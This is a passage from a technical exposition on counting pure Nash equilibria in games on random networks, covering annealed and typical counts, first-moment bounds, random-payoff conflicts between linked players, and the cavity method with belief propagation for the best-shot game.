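| Configuration model, half the players with degree 1 and half with degree 3 | 1 or 3, average 2 | 0 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 3/4, average 1.5 |

Substituting the Poisson distribution into the formula for q(r) gives the same distribution. According to *Random graphs as models of networks*, this is why Erdős–Rényi networks are particularly easy to analyse.

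### Short loops are rare

Loops make calculation difficult because they let a player's action affect its neighbours along several routes at once. In a large random network with a fixed average degree, few players are near a short loop.

To count the loops of length L in an Erdős–Rényi network, start with the N(N − 1)…(N − L + 1) ordered lists of L different players. Each possible loop corresponds to 2L of these lists, because a list can start at any of the L players and run in either direction. All L links of a given loop exist with probability (z/N)^L. The expected number of loops is therefore

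N(N − 1)…(N − L + 1) / (2L) × (z/N)^L ≈ z^L / (2L).

Because the powers of N cancel, a network with z = 4 has on average about 11 triangles, 32 loops of length four and 102 of length five, whether it has ten thousand players or a billion. For random regular networks, Chen and colleagues give the average number of loops of length L as (K − 1)^L / (2L), which is 4.5 triangles for K = 4.

The number of short loops stays bounded as N grows, so the fraction of players within any fixed distance of a short loop shrinks to zero. The network around a typical player is therefore a tree, and the network is called locally tree-like. *The Role of Masks in Mitigating Viral Spread on Networks* (2021) describes this tree for the configuration model. The number of branches at the starting player follows the degree distribution, and the number of further branches at each later player follows the excess degree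 distribution.

The network as a whole still has many loops, but most of them are long. In an Erdős–Rényi network with z = 4 and a million players, about 256 players are four steps away from a given player. They form about 33,000 pairs, and each pair is linked with probability 4 in a million, so a link between any of them is unlikely. About 1,000 players are five steps away, and the expected number of links between them is about two.

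The cavity method relies on the network being locally tree-like. If one player is removed from a tree, no path connects its former neighbours, so their actions become independent. In a locally tree-like network, only long paths connect them, and the method treats their actions as independent if influence fades along those paths. Many real social networks have far more triangles than these ensembles.

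### Typical and annealed counts

An ensemble is informative if most of its networks are alike in the ways that matter. Many quantities, measured per player, take nearly the same value on almost every large network. *Annealed central limit theorems for the Ising model on random graphs* (2015) calls this property self-averaging.

Chen and colleagues prove a result of this kind for Z, a weighted count of all independent sets, maximal or not, in which each member of a set contributes a factor to its weight. In the configuration model with equal degrees, the probability that ln Z differs from its average by more than u is at most 2 exp(−cu²/N), for some positive constant c. Deviations in ln Z are therefore typically of order √N at most, and those in (ln Z)/N of order 1/√N at most. They prove this by revealing the random pairing one link at a time. Changing one pair replaces two links with two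 others, which changes ln Z by at most a constant. The total deviation is a sum of many bounded steps that largely cancel, as in a long series of coin tosses.

The same argument works for the number of best-shot equilibria on random regular networks. After two links are replaced, any equilibrium of the old network can be turned into an equilibrium of the new one by changing the actions of only the four players involved and their neighbours. Each new equilibrium can come from only a limited number of old ones, so the number of equilibria changes by at most a constant factor.

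These results concern the logarithm of the number of equilibria. The number itself grows exponentially with N, so two networks with slightly different growth rates have very different numbers of equilibria. A few exceptional networks can therefore dominate the average number.

Suppose 300 players form 100 separate groups of three. Each group independently forms a triangle with probability 1/2 and otherwise has no links. A triangle has three best-shot equilibria, and a group without links has one, in which all three players contribute. A network with T triangles therefore has 3^T equilibria.

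A typical network has about 50 triangles and so about 3^50, or 7 × 10^23, equilibria. Each group multiplies the count by 3 or by 1 with equal probability, so by 2 on average. Because the groups are independent, the average count over the ensemble is 2^100, or 1.3 × 10^30. This is almost two million times the typical count, and only about 3 networks in 1,000 have at least that many equilibria. Networks with at least 75 triangles contribute more than half of the average, although the chance of drawing one is about 3 in 10 million.

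The average over the ensemble is the annealed count, and the number that almost every network has is the typical count, which physicists also call "quenched". The difference between them comes from the order of two operations:

| | Growth rate per player | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | average of ln(number of equilibria), divided by N | (ln 3)/6 ≈ 0.183 |
| Annealed | ln(average number of equilibria), divided by N | (ln 2)/3 ≈ 0.231 |

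The gap remains as more groups are added. The annealed rate is never below the typical rate, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). An annealed count is therefore an upper limit on the count to expect in a typical network.

*Statistical Mechanics of Random Matrices* (2026) works through a similar example for the eigenvalues of a network with very few links, which consists almost entirely of isolated players and isolated pairs. The typical calculation separates the contributions of these two kinds of component, but the annealed calculation blurs them together.

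The two rates can also be equal. According to *Connection between Annealed Free Energy and Belief Propagation* (2011), this happens for any regular ensemble if replica symmetry holds. For games, replica symmetry means that the equilibria form one connected group with short-range correlations. For the coordination game on random regular networks, Dall'Asta finds that the annealed count is correct when all players have the same threshold. When thresholds vary at random, it is only an upper bound, because unusual draws of the thresholds can raise the average.

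### The average number of best-shot equilibria

The annealed count is often much easier to calculate than the typical one. Dall'Asta and colleagues use it to bound the possible densities of contributors in the best-shot game. This is called a first-moment calculation because "first moment" is another name for the average.

Let X_M be the number of equilibria with exactly M contributors on an Erdős–Rényi network. Its average is

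average of X_M = C(N, M) × (1 − p)^(M(M−1)/2) × [1 − (1 − p)^M]^(N−M).

C(N, M) is the number of ways to choose M contributors from N players. The next factor is the probability that none of the M(M − 1)/2 pairs of contributors is linked. The last factor is the probability that every non-contributor has at least one contributing neighbour, since each non-contributor has none with probability (1 − p)^M. The probabilities multiply because they involve different pairs of players. Links between two non-contributors do not matter.

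The formula is easy to check for two players. It gives an average of 2p equilibria with one contributor and 1 − p with two. This is correct, because two linked players have two equilibria with one contributor each, and two unlinked players have one equilibrium, in which both contribute.

For large N, set p = z/N and M = ρN, where ρ is the density of contributors. The average then grows as exp(N s1(ρ)), with

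s1(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ) − zρ²/2 + (1 − ρ) ln(1 − exp(−zρ)).

The first two terms come from C(N, M), the number of ways to choose the contributors. The term −zρ²/2 comes from the requirement that no two contributors are linked. There are about ρ²N²/2 pairs of contributors, each linked with probability z/N, so the probability that no pair is linked is about exp(−Nzρ²/2). The final term comes from the requirement that each of the (1 − ρ)N non-contributors has at least one contributing neighbour. A non-contributor has zρ contributing neighbours on average and has none with probability exp(−zρ).

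For z = 4, the terms have the following values at three densities:

| Density ρ | Choosing contributors | No links between them | Everyone else supplied | s1(ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.500 | −0.080 | −0.477 | −0.057 |
| 0.37 | 0.659 | −0.274 | −0.163 | 0.222 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | −0.720 | −0.038 | −0.085 |

The main difficulty is supplying everyone else when there are few contributors, and keeping the contributors apart when there are many. The function peaks at 0.222 near ρ = 0.37, well below the Moon–Moser limit of (ln 3)/3, or 0.366. It is negative below ρ = 0.216 and above ρ = 0.564.

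Where s1 is negative, the average number of equilibria shrinks exponentially as N grows. With 1,000 players and a density of 0.20, it is below e^(−56), or about 10^(−24). Markov's inequality turns this into a statement about individual networks:

probability that X_M ≥ 1 ≤ average of X_M.

The inequality holds because X_M is a non-negative integer, so every network that has an equilibrium with M contributors adds at least its own probability to the average. There are at most N + 1 values of M to consider, so their exponentially small probabilities still have an exponentially small sum. Almost every large network with z = 4 therefore has no equilibria at densities clearly below 0.216 or above 0.564.

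Between these limits the average is exponentially large, but a typical network may still have no equilibria at a given density, because rare networks may account for most of the average, as in the triangle example. Every network has at least one best-shot equilibrium, so almost every large network must have one in this range, but the average does not determine its density.

A common way to prove existence is to calculate the second moment, the average of X_M². The probability that X_M is at least 1 cannot be lower than the square of the average of X_M divided by the average of X_M². If this ratio stayed well above zero, equilibria would exist on a substantial share of networks. Dall'Asta and colleagues find that it tends to zero on both Erdős–Rényi and random regular networks, because the average of X_M² grows faster than the square of the average of X_M. The method therefore does not prove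 that equilibria exist on these networks.

The first-moment limits can also be loose. For random regular networks, Dall'Asta and colleagues use a similar formula that treats links as independent, and for K = 4 it allows contributor densities ρ from 0.20 to 0.578. Counting links lowers the maximum to 1/2, because the contributors' ρNK links all lead to non-contributors, which have only (1 − ρ)NK link ends to receive them. Cavity estimates narrow the range further in both ensembles.

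## When random payoffs leave no pure equilibrium

The best-shot and coordination games always have a pure equilibrium because each has a potential. Most other games have no potential, and conflicts between their players' interests can rule out a pure equilibrium. In *Connectivity and equilibrium in random games*, Constantinos Daskalakis, Alexandros Dimakis and Elchanan Mossel studied how often this happens when the payoffs are completely random and the network is the game's only structure.

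### Random payoff tables

Daskalakis and colleagues give each player two actions and draw every entry in its local payoff table independently from a continuous distribution, so ties never occur. For each combination of the neighbours' actions, the player's two actions are equally likely to be the better one. The best responses of a player with K neighbours are therefore equivalent to 2^K tosses of a fair coin. This holds for any continuous distribution, even if the distribution differs between players.

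At any given profile, each player is playing a best response with probability 1/2. These N events are independent because they depend on different players' tables, so the profile is an equilibrium with probability 2^(−N). There are 2^N profiles, which gives

average number of equilibria = 2^N × 2^(−N) = 1.

This holds on every network, from one with no links to one in which everyone is linked to everyone else. The first-moment calculation that bounded the density of best-shot equilibria therefore doesn't help here, because Markov's inequality shows only that an equilibrium exists with probability at most 1.

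Two linked players with no other neighbours show how different games can share this average. Each player's best responses follow one of four equally likely rules: always play 0, always play 1, copy the other player, or do the opposite. The 16 combinations of rules give:

| Rules of the two players | Probability | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| At least one always plays the same action | 3/4 | 1 |
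| Both copy, or both do the opposite | 1/8 | 2 |
| One copies and the other does the opposite | 1/8 | 0 |

The average is 3/4 + 2/8 = 1. The last row is matching pennies.

If 100 players form 50 separate pairs, an equilibrium exists only if none of the pairs is playing matching pennies. The probability of this is (7/8)^50, or about 1 in 800. The average number of equilibria is still 1, because the few games with any equilibria have about 800 on average.

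### Two transitions

On Erdős–Rényi networks, Daskalakis and colleagues find that adding links first removes equilibria and later brings them back:

| Average degree z | With a million players | Probability that a pure equilibrium exists |
|---|---|---|
| c/N, for a constant c | About c/2 links in the whole network | About e^(−c/16) |
| Well above 1/N, but below 0.5 ln N | Up to 6.9 | Tends to 0 |
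| Between 0.5 ln N and 2 ln N | 6.9 to 27.6 | Unknown |
| Above 2 ln N | Above 27.6 | Tends to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63 |

In the first row, links are so rare that almost surely no two share a player. Each link is a matching-pennies game with probability 1/8, and players without links choose their better action. With one link on average in the whole network (c = 2), a pure equilibrium exists with probability about 0.88.

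In the last row, the number of equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Under that distribution, there is a 37% chance of no equilibrium, a 37% chance of one, an 18% chance of two and an 8% chance of more. Mathematicians already knew this result for games in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Daskalakis and colleagues show that it also holds on much sparser networks.

A Poisson distribution describes the number of rare events that are nearly independent, and equilibria are nearly independent of one another when the network has enough links. Suppose one profile is an equilibrium and k players then switch actions. Everyone with a neighbour among those k players now faces a new combination of actions, so a fresh coin toss decides whether their own action is a best response. If every small group of k players has at least αk neighbours in total, the new profile is an equilibrium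 with probability at most 2^(−αk). There are fewer than N^k such groups, so a second equilibrium close to the first is unlikely if 2^α is well above N, which requires α to be above log₂ N, or about 1.44 ln N.

The range between 0.5 ln N and 2 ln N was open in 2011 and appears to remain so. *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2025) extends the Poisson result from two actions to any bounded number. But its theorem requires every player to have more than log₂ N neighbours, and an Erdős–Rényi network in the open range almost surely has players with fewer.

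### A conflict that outsiders cannot resolve

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that equilibria are absent by looking for a small part of the network that rules out an equilibrium by itself. They can't use the average number of equilibria for this, because it is always 1.

The simplest case is an isolated link, whose two players have no other neighbours. If they are playing matching pennies, one of them always wants to switch, whatever happens elsewhere, so a single such link rules out a pure equilibrium. An Erdős–Rényi network has about (Nz/2) e^(−2z) isolated links on average, since there are Nz/2 links and each end has no further neighbours with probability e^(−z). One in eight of these isolated links is a matching-pennies game. With a million players and z = 4, this gives about 84 matching-pennies links on average.

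For a fixed z, the number of conflicts grows in proportion to N. If z grows with N, isolated links disappear just above z = 0.5 ln N, so the proof does not extend beyond that point. Daskalakis and colleagues leave open whether other obstacles to a pure equilibrium remain after these conflicts disappear.

A random regular network with K = 3 has no isolated links, but a similar conflict can arise between two linked players, A and B, who each have two other neighbours. Suppose that, whatever those other neighbours do, A's best response is to copy B and B's best response is to do the opposite of A. Then A and B cannot both be playing best responses.

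The probability of this conflict is small but does not depend on N. A has three neighbours and so eight coin tosses, which must all come out as "copy B". B's eight tosses must all come out as "do the opposite of A". The roles can be reversed, so if A and B have no neighbour in common, the probability is 2 × 2^(−16), or 1 in 32,768. A network with a million players has 1.5 million links, and therefore about 46 such conflicts on average.

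Daskalakis and colleagues prove a more general result with a cruder bound. If two linked players have at most d neighbours each, they are in such a conflict with probability at least (1/8)^(2^(2d−2)). For d = 3 this is only about 4 × 10^(−15), but any positive constant is enough for the proof. If m links satisfy this condition and no two of them share a player, an equilibrium exists with probability at most

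exp(−m (1/8)^(2^(2d−2))).

When degrees stay bounded and the number of links grows in proportion to N, m also grows in proportion to N. Random games on long lines, large grids and large random regular networks therefore almost surely have no pure equilibrium. Checking each link for a conflict is usually enough to prove that a particular game on one of these networks has none, although such proofs can be very hard in general.

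These conflicts are common because influence runs in both directions along a link. *Fixed points of Boolean networks with sparse connections* (Marcus, Turner and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem with one-way links. Each site is on or off, according to a random rule that depends on the states of the sites that link to it. A fixed point is a state of the whole network that the rules leave unchanged, so it corresponds to an equilibrium if the rules are best responses.

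The average number of fixed points is again exactly 1. But if sites have an average of C incoming links and C is below 2, a fixed point exists with probability √(1 − C/2) on large networks. For C = 1 this is about 71%, however large the network is. A conflict requires a closed loop of influence, and every two-way link is such a loop. With random one-way links, the number of short loops stays bounded as the network grows, and so does the number of conflicts.

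### Approximate equilibria

Players might tolerate a small loss rather than switch actions. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own action. Ramezanpour and colleagues study these approximate equilibria on random regular networks, with payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

Switching gains a player more than ε with probability (1 − ε)²/2, so at a given profile a player is content with probability (1 + 2ε − ε²)/2. Multiplying over N players and adding up 2^N profiles gives an average of (1 + 2ε − ε²)^N approximate equilibria. The annealed entropy, which is the growth rate of this average, is

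ln(1 + 2ε − ε²).

The exponential growth rate of the average number of approximate equilibria is zero at ε = 0 and positive for any larger tolerance. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 players, the average is about 10^75. Yet Ramezanpour and colleagues show that for any ε below 1, almost every sufficiently large network has no approximate equilibrium, because large networks almost surely contain a pair of players in a conflict where one of them can always gain more than ε by switching.

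The network size at which equilibria disappear depends strongly on the tolerance. For K = 3, the probability of the two-player conflict is multiplied by (1 − ε)^32, because each of the 16 coin tosses must favour the right action by more than ε. The average number of conflicts falls from 46 per million players to about 1.6 per million at ε = 0.1 and about one per 100 trillion at ε = 0.5. Larger groups of players may also be in conflict, so equilibria could disappear in smaller networks than these figures suggest.

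In numerical tests, Ramezanpour and colleagues find approximate equilibria only above a critical tolerance, which increases with the network size N. They conclude that this tolerance approaches 1 as N goes to infinity. At a tolerance of 1, every strategy profile is an approximate equilibrium because no payoff difference can exceed 1. A network of realistic size may therefore have approximate equilibria at moderate tolerances, even though an infinite one does not.

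By contrast, Pradelski and Tarbush prove that for any ε above 0, an approximate equilibrium exists with probability tending to 1 on well-connected networks, where every small group of players has enough neighbours. The required number of neighbours per player is again proportional to ln N, and is about 1.93 ln N for uniform payoffs and ε = 0.1. The average number of approximate equilibria is the same as on sparse networks, but here it correctly indicates that they exist, because no local conflicts rule them out.

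### Planting an equilibrium

Ramezanpour and colleagues also construct random games that are certain to have an equilibrium. They choose a profile at random, compare each player's two payoffs given its neighbours' actions in that profile, and swap the two payoffs if the player would prefer to switch. The chosen profile is then an equilibrium, and all the other payoffs remain random.

Planting one equilibrium in this way produces exponentially many. Suppose that two linked players in a random regular network with K = 3 both switch away from the planted profile. These two players and their four other neighbours now each face a new combination of neighbours' actions. The planting did not affect their payoffs at these combinations, so each of the six is playing a best response with probability 1/2, and the new profile is also an equilibrium with probability 1/64.

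A large network has many such pairs that are too far apart to affect one another. If M of them can switch in this way, they can do so independently, which gives at least 2^M equilibria. Since M grows in proportion to N, the number of equilibria grows exponentially in N. These equilibria are exact (ε = 0) and persist as the network grows.

This also explains how the average number of equilibria can be 1 in the original model when almost every large sparse game has none. Planting is equivalent to drawing a game from the original model with probability proportional to its number of equilibria. The average therefore comes from extremely rare games with exponentially many equilibria.

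### Conformists, rebels and stubborn players

Completely random payoffs are an extreme assumption, since people's reactions to their neighbours usually follow some pattern. But the same kind of conflict also arises when players have simple, familiar motives. *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* (Pei, Cao and Zhang, 2026) studies a population of conformists, rebels and stubborn players, with any number m of actions. A conformist's payoff is the number of neighbours who take the same action, so conformists choose the most common action among their neighbours. A rebel's payoff is the number who take a different action, so rebels choose the least common. Stubborn players never change their action.

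Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026), in *Network games with heterogeneous players*, show that two-action games in which some players want to coordinate and others want to do the opposite can be rewritten with these types by adding stubborn neighbours, whose actions are fixed. For example, a rebel with three ordinary neighbours and two stubborn neighbours fixed at 1 takes action 1 only if none of the three ordinary neighbours does, like a best-shot player. A conformist with the same neighbours takes action 1 if at least one of the three does, like a coordination player with a threshold of 1/3.

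Pei and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists on any network if either of two conditions holds:

- No conformist is linked to a rebel.
- For some action a, at least half of each conformist's neighbours are either conformists or stubborn players fixed at a.

In the first case, the game splits into two games, one between conformists and stubborn players and the other between rebels and stubborn players, and each has a potential. In the second case, if all conformists play a, none of them gains by switching. We can then treat them as stubborn, which leaves only the rebels to choose, and their game has a potential.

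A two-action game in which every link joins a conformist to a rebel can have a pure equilibrium, but only if each player's neighbours are split equally between the two actions. In equilibrium, each conformist agrees with at least half of its neighbours and each rebel with at most half. Since every link has one conformist and one rebel, the first condition implies that at least half of all links join players who agree, and the second that at most half do. Exactly half must therefore do so, which requires every player to agree with exactly half of its neighbours. This is possible on a ring of four players, but not if any player has an odd number of neighbours.

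A large random network almost certainly contains conflicts that rule out a pure equilibrium. One example is a conformist linked to a rebel, where each one's other neighbours are all stubborn and divided equally among the m actions. The stubborn neighbours' influences cancel out, so the conformist wants to match the rebel while the rebel wants to differ from the conformist, and no pair of actions satisfies both.

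Pei and colleagues prove that the probability of an equilibrium tends to zero as N grows, under three assumptions. First, the average squared degree stays bounded. Second, the number of links between players of suitable degree grows in proportion to N, where a degree is suitable if it is below some fixed limit and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by m. Third, players' types are independent of one another and of the network, and every type, including the stubborn type for each action, has a positive probability.

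Each suitable link then has at least a fixed positive probability of being an unavoidable conflict, so the average number of conflicts grows in proportion to N. The variance of this number grows no faster than N, because conflicts on distant links are independent. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of no conflict is at most of order 1/N. Erdős–Rényi networks with a fixed average degree meet the conditions on the network, since their isolated links alone provide enough suitable links.

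In simulations with three actions and 100 to 1,500 players, Pei and colleagues let players switch to best responses one at a time from ten random starting profiles. This process found an equilibrium less often as the network grew. The conflict used in the proof cannot explain much of this decline. With 1,500 players, an average degree of 4 and the proportions of types in the simulations, a network contains only about 0.2 such conflicts on average, and far fewer at the higher degrees tested. Either other conflicts ruled out equilibria, or the process failed to find equilibria that existed.

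### The contrast with potential games

A network that mixes the two types may have no pure equilibrium, even though a network of either type alone always has one. The effect of a single link explains why. Actions are strategic complements between two conformists and strategic substitutes between two rebels. In both cases, the two players affect each other in the same way, so one term in a potential function can represent the link for both.

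The effects between a conformist and a rebel have opposite signs. If both start by playing 0, the rebel switches to 1, the conformist follows, the rebel returns to 0, and the conformist follows again. Both are then back at 0 even though each switch benefited the player who made it, and a game with a potential cannot have such a cycle.

Randomness alone does not remove equilibria either. *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (2022) notes that any potential game has the same pure equilibria as some game in which all players receive the same payoff. If two players with two actions each share one random payoff table, the profile with the highest payoff is an equilibrium, so the probability of having none is zero, compared with 1/8 for independent payoffs. The average number of equilibria rises from 1 to 4/3. With N players who all affect one another, a profile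 is an equilibrium if its payoff is higher than those of the N profiles that differ from it in one player's action. This has probability 1/(N + 1), so the average number of equilibria is 2^N/(N + 1), or about 50,000 for 20 players.

Pradelski and Tarbush find that when every player is linked to every other, a slight positive correlation between players' payoffs at each profile is enough to make the probability of an equilibrium tend to 1, even if the correlation shrinks in proportion to 1/N. This result does not carry over directly to sparse networks, where a single pair of players in conflict can still rule out an equilibrium.

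Ramezanpour and colleagues also combine random payoffs with the structure of the best-shot game. For each combination of neighbours' actions, they swap a player's two payoffs if necessary, so that contributing is better exactly when no neighbour contributes. The payoff sizes are still random and affect which equilibrium has the highest total payoff. The equilibria are the maximal independent sets of the network, so at least one always exists, and their number depends only on the network.

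## Counting equilibria with the cavity method

The cavity method estimates the number of equilibria on a typical large network, or on one particular network, without checking every profile or relying on the annealed count. Removing a player from a locally tree-like network leaves nearly separate branches, one for each neighbour, so one can count the possibilities in each branch and combine the results.

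Physicists developed the method in the 1980s to study spin glasses, which are magnets whose atoms interact in conflicting ways. Each atom's magnetic direction is called its spin, and in simple models it points up or down, much as a player here has two actions. According to *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning* (2026), physicists did not know that the simplest version of the method was closely related to belief propagation, an algorithm for estimating probabilities in systems of linked variables. In *The Bethe lattice spin glass revisited*, Mézard and Parisi applied the cavity method to random regular networks, where each spin interacts with only a few others, and pointed out that many optimisation problems have the same structure.

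### A weighted count

The cavity method adds a weight to the earlier sum over best-response indicators I_i, which gives the number of equilibria:

Z(λ) = sum over all profiles of I_1 I_2 … I_N × exp(λ × number of players taking action 1).

We call λ the tilt. At λ = 0 every equilibrium has weight 1, so Z is the number of equilibria. A positive tilt gives more weight to equilibria in which many players take action 1, and a negative tilt gives more weight to those in which few do.

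For example, the best-shot game on a chain of five players has four equilibria. The contributors are players 1, 3 and 5 in one equilibrium, and 1 and 4, 2 and 4, or 2 and 5 in the others. Therefore Z(λ) = 3 exp(2λ) + exp(3λ), which is 4 at λ = 0. At λ = ln 3, the equilibrium with three contributors has weight 27, as much as the other three together.

### The cavity equation

Suppose the network is a tree and players i and j are neighbours. The branch from i to j consists of i and everyone whose path to j passes through i. The cavity message η_{i→j}(x_i, x_j) is the probability that i and j take the actions x_i and x_j when the network contains only this branch and j. Everyone in the branch must play a best response, but j may take either action. The method is named after the cavity left in the network by removing j's other neighbours.

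Player i's other neighbours each have a branch of their own. Once x_i is fixed, these branches affect one another only through i's best-response condition, since no other path connects them. The weight of a combination of actions is therefore a product of one factor per branch:

η_{i→j}(x_i, x_j) = (1/z_{i→j}) exp(λx_i) × sum over the actions of i's other neighbours k of [I_i × product over k of η_{k→i}(x_k, x_i)].

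The indicator I_i keeps only the combinations in which x_i is a best response to x_j and the actions of the other neighbours. The constant z_{i→j} makes the four values of the message sum to 1.

On a tree, the calculation starts with the players who have only one neighbour. They have no incoming branches, so their messages depend only on their own best responses. Every other message can be computed once the messages coming into it are known, and all the messages are exact. The tree algorithm of Kearns and colleagues moves through the network in the same way. Ramezanpour and colleagues point out that its first phase is a simplified form of belief propagation, in which a message records only whether a pair of actions is possible, not how probable it is. More generally, *Computing Pure Nash Equilibria via Markov Random Fields* translates network games into probability models to which many message-passing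 algorithms apply.

A network with loops may have no outer players to start from. Belief propagation therefore starts with arbitrary messages and applies the cavity equation repeatedly until the messages stop changing, which is called a fixed point. Each link has two messages, one in each direction, so a network of a million players with three neighbours each has three million messages.

### Why a message needs both players' actions

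In an ordinary spin model, each interaction involves only the two spins joined by a link. The branch rooted at i therefore affects its neighbor j only through i's spin, so the message from i to j needs only one number, the probability that i's spin points up when j is absent. The interaction between i and j enters in the next step.

In a game, x_j also affects whether x_i is a best response. Suppose that, in the best-shot game, neither player i nor any of its neighbours other than j contributes. Player i's choice is then a best response only if j contributes. If another neighbour already provided the good, i's choice would be a best response whatever j did, but a message about x_i alone would be the same in both cases. The message therefore needs four probabilities, and only three are independent because the four add up to 1.

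*(Dis)assortative Partitions on Random Regular Graphs* (Behrens, Arpino and colleagues, 2022) explains the same point in terms of loops. It studies ways of dividing a network into two groups so that every player has at least a given number of neighbours in its own group. If each action is a variable and each player's condition is a constraint, the actions of two neighbours appear together in both players' constraints. This creates a short loop at every link, even on a tree. Treating the pair of actions on each link as one variable removes these loops. *Minority Takeover in Majority Dynamics* (2025) uses similar pair messages for the successive actions of players who keep adjusting to the majority of their neighbours.

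Independent sets that need not be maximal show the contrast. Their only requirement is that no link has a contributor at both ends, so a single number is enough. If r is the probability that a player contributes when one neighbour is absent, Dall'Asta and colleagues give the equation for a random regular network as

r = exp(λ)(1 − r)^(K−1) / [1 + exp(λ)(1 − r)^(K−1)].

The additional requirement that every non-contributor has a contributing neighbour is what makes pair messages necessary.

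### From messages to the number of equilibria

Two kinds of sum turn the messages into an estimate of Z. The player term Z_i combines all the branches that meet at player i, and the link term Z_ij joins the two branches at the ends of a link:

Z_i = sum over the actions of i and its neighbours of [exp(λx_i) I_i × product over neighbours k of η_{k→i}(x_k, x_i)],

Z_ij = sum over x_i and x_j of η_{i→j}(x_i, x_j) η_{j→i}(x_j, x_i).

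The estimate is

ln Z = (sum over players of ln Z_i) − (sum over links of ln Z_ij).

Physicists call −ln Z a free energy, and they call this approximation the Bethe free energy. The approximation subtracts the link terms because each link belongs to two players, so the player terms count it twice.

The formula is exact on a tree. If the messages were total weights instead of probabilities, every player term and every link term would equal Z, because the branches around any player or link make up the whole tree. A tree has N players and N − 1 links, so dividing the product of the player terms by the product of the link terms would leave Z. Turning the weights into probabilities divides each message by a constant, but these constants cancel because each message appears in one player term and one link term.

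Two linked players with no other neighbours are a simple example. If each wants to copy the other, both player terms are 1 and the link term is 1/2, so Z = 2. This is correct, since they can both play 0 or both play 1. If one wants to copy and the other to do the opposite, as in matching pennies, the two messages have no pair of actions in common, so the link term is 0 and there is no equilibrium. Ramezanpour and colleagues find similar contradictions between messages on larger networks with random payoffs when players tolerate only small losses.

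For random regular networks, Mézard and Parisi, in *The cavity method at zero temperature*, justify the subtraction by comparing networks of different sizes. Their argument concerns the energy of a spin glass, but it also works for ln Z. Suppose that 2K players in a large network each lack one neighbour. Adding K links between them completes a regular network. Adding two new players instead, each linked to K of the 2K players, completes a regular network that is larger by two. The two extra players therefore raise ln Z by twice the logarithm of a player term, minus K times the logarithm of a link term. Per player, this gives

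(ln Z)/N = ln Z_player − (K/2) ln Z_link.

### Using the tilt to reach other densities

The messages also give the probability that each player takes action 1, which is the sum of the terms of Z_i with x_i = 1, divided by Z_i. Averaging this probability over players gives the density ρ of players taking action 1 at the chosen tilt.

There are about exp(N s(ρ)) equilibria at density ρ, where s(ρ) is the entropy, and each has weight exp(Nλρ). Adding up the densities gives

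Z(λ) ≈ sum over ρ of exp(N[s(ρ) + λρ]).

On a large network, the density with the highest value of s(ρ) + λρ dominates this sum. With 10,000 players, an advantage of only 0.01 multiplies the weight by exp(100), or about 10^43. Writing φ(λ) for (ln Z)/N, this means that

φ(λ) = maximum over ρ of [s(ρ) + λρ].

This relation between φ and s is called a Legendre transform. At the maximum, the slope of s(ρ) is −λ, so changing the tilt selects a different density. Since the cavity method provides both φ and ρ, the entropy at that density is

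s(ρ) = φ(λ) − λρ.

Repeating the calculation for many values of λ traces the entropy curve. λ = 0 gives the top of the curve, where the slope is zero. Most equilibria have the density at this point, and the entropy there is the growth rate of the total number of equilibria. If the curve has a dip, no value of λ selects the densities inside it, because some density outside the dip always has more weight.

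### Three messages for the best-shot game

In the best-shot game, Dall'Asta and colleagues reduce the messages to three probabilities. They describe player i when its neighbour j is absent:

- p_c is the probability that i contributes.
- p_s is the probability that i free rides and is already served, because at least one of its other neighbours contributes.
- p_n is the probability that i free rides and needs j to contribute, because none of its other neighbours does.

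The weights p_c, p_s and p_n contain the same information as the pair message. If i contributes, j must not, and the weight is p_c. If neither contributes, i must already be served, so the weight is p_s. If only j contributes, i may be in either free-riding state, so the weight is p_s + p_n.

On a random regular network, all messages can take the same values, and the cavity equations become

p_c = exp(λ)(1 − p_c)^(K−1) / z

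p_s = [(1 − p_n)^(K−1) − p_s^(K−1)] / z

p_n = p_s^(K−1) / z

where z = exp(λ)(1 − p_c)^(K−1) + (1 − p_n)^(K−1) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Each equation describes what i's K − 1 neighbours other than j must be doing. If i contributes, they must all free ride, in either state, because i serves them. If i does not contribute, none of them can need i, so each must contribute or be served by someone else. Player i is served if at least one of them contributes, so the second equation subtracts the case in which none does. In that case, all of them free ride and are served by others, and i needs j.

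The player and link terms are

Z_player = exp(λ)(1 − p_c)^K + (1 − p_n)^K − p_s^K,

Z_link = p_s² + 2p_c(p_s + p_n).

The link term covers two cases. In the first, neither player contributes and each has another neighbor who does. In the second, exactly one player contributes and the other can be in either free-riding state. The probability that a player contributes is the first part of Z_player divided by Z_player.

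### Checking the method on a chain

On the chain of five players, the method should find the four equilibria listed above. With λ = 0 and without dividing by z, the messages are simply counts of the possible arrangements to the left of each link:

| Message | Contributing | Served | Needing the next player |
|---|---|---|---|
| From player 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| From player 2 to 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| From player 3 to 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
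| From player 4 to 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Player 1's only neighbour is player 2, so player 1 either contributes or needs player 2 to contribute. Each later row follows from the one above. A player can contribute if the previous player is served or needs it to. A free rider is served if the previous player contributes, and needs the next player to contribute if the previous player is served.

Player 5 contributes if player 4 does not, which can happen in 1 + 1 = 2 ways, and free rides if player 4 contributes, which can also happen in 2 ways. This gives the correct total of four.

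The Bethe formula gives the same number. With each message normalized to sum to 1, the player terms along the chain are 1, 2/3, 1, 2/3 and 1, and the link terms are 1/2, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/2. The product of the player terms is 4/9 and the product of the link terms is 1/9, so their ratio is 4. The messages also give the middle player a 1/4 probability of contributing, which is correct because it contributes in one of the four equilibria.

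### The solution for three neighbours

For K = 3 and λ = 0, the equations are

p_c = (1 − p_c)²/z, p_s = [(1 − p_n)² − p_s²]/z, p_n = p_s²/z,

with z = (1 − p_c)² + (1 − p_n)².

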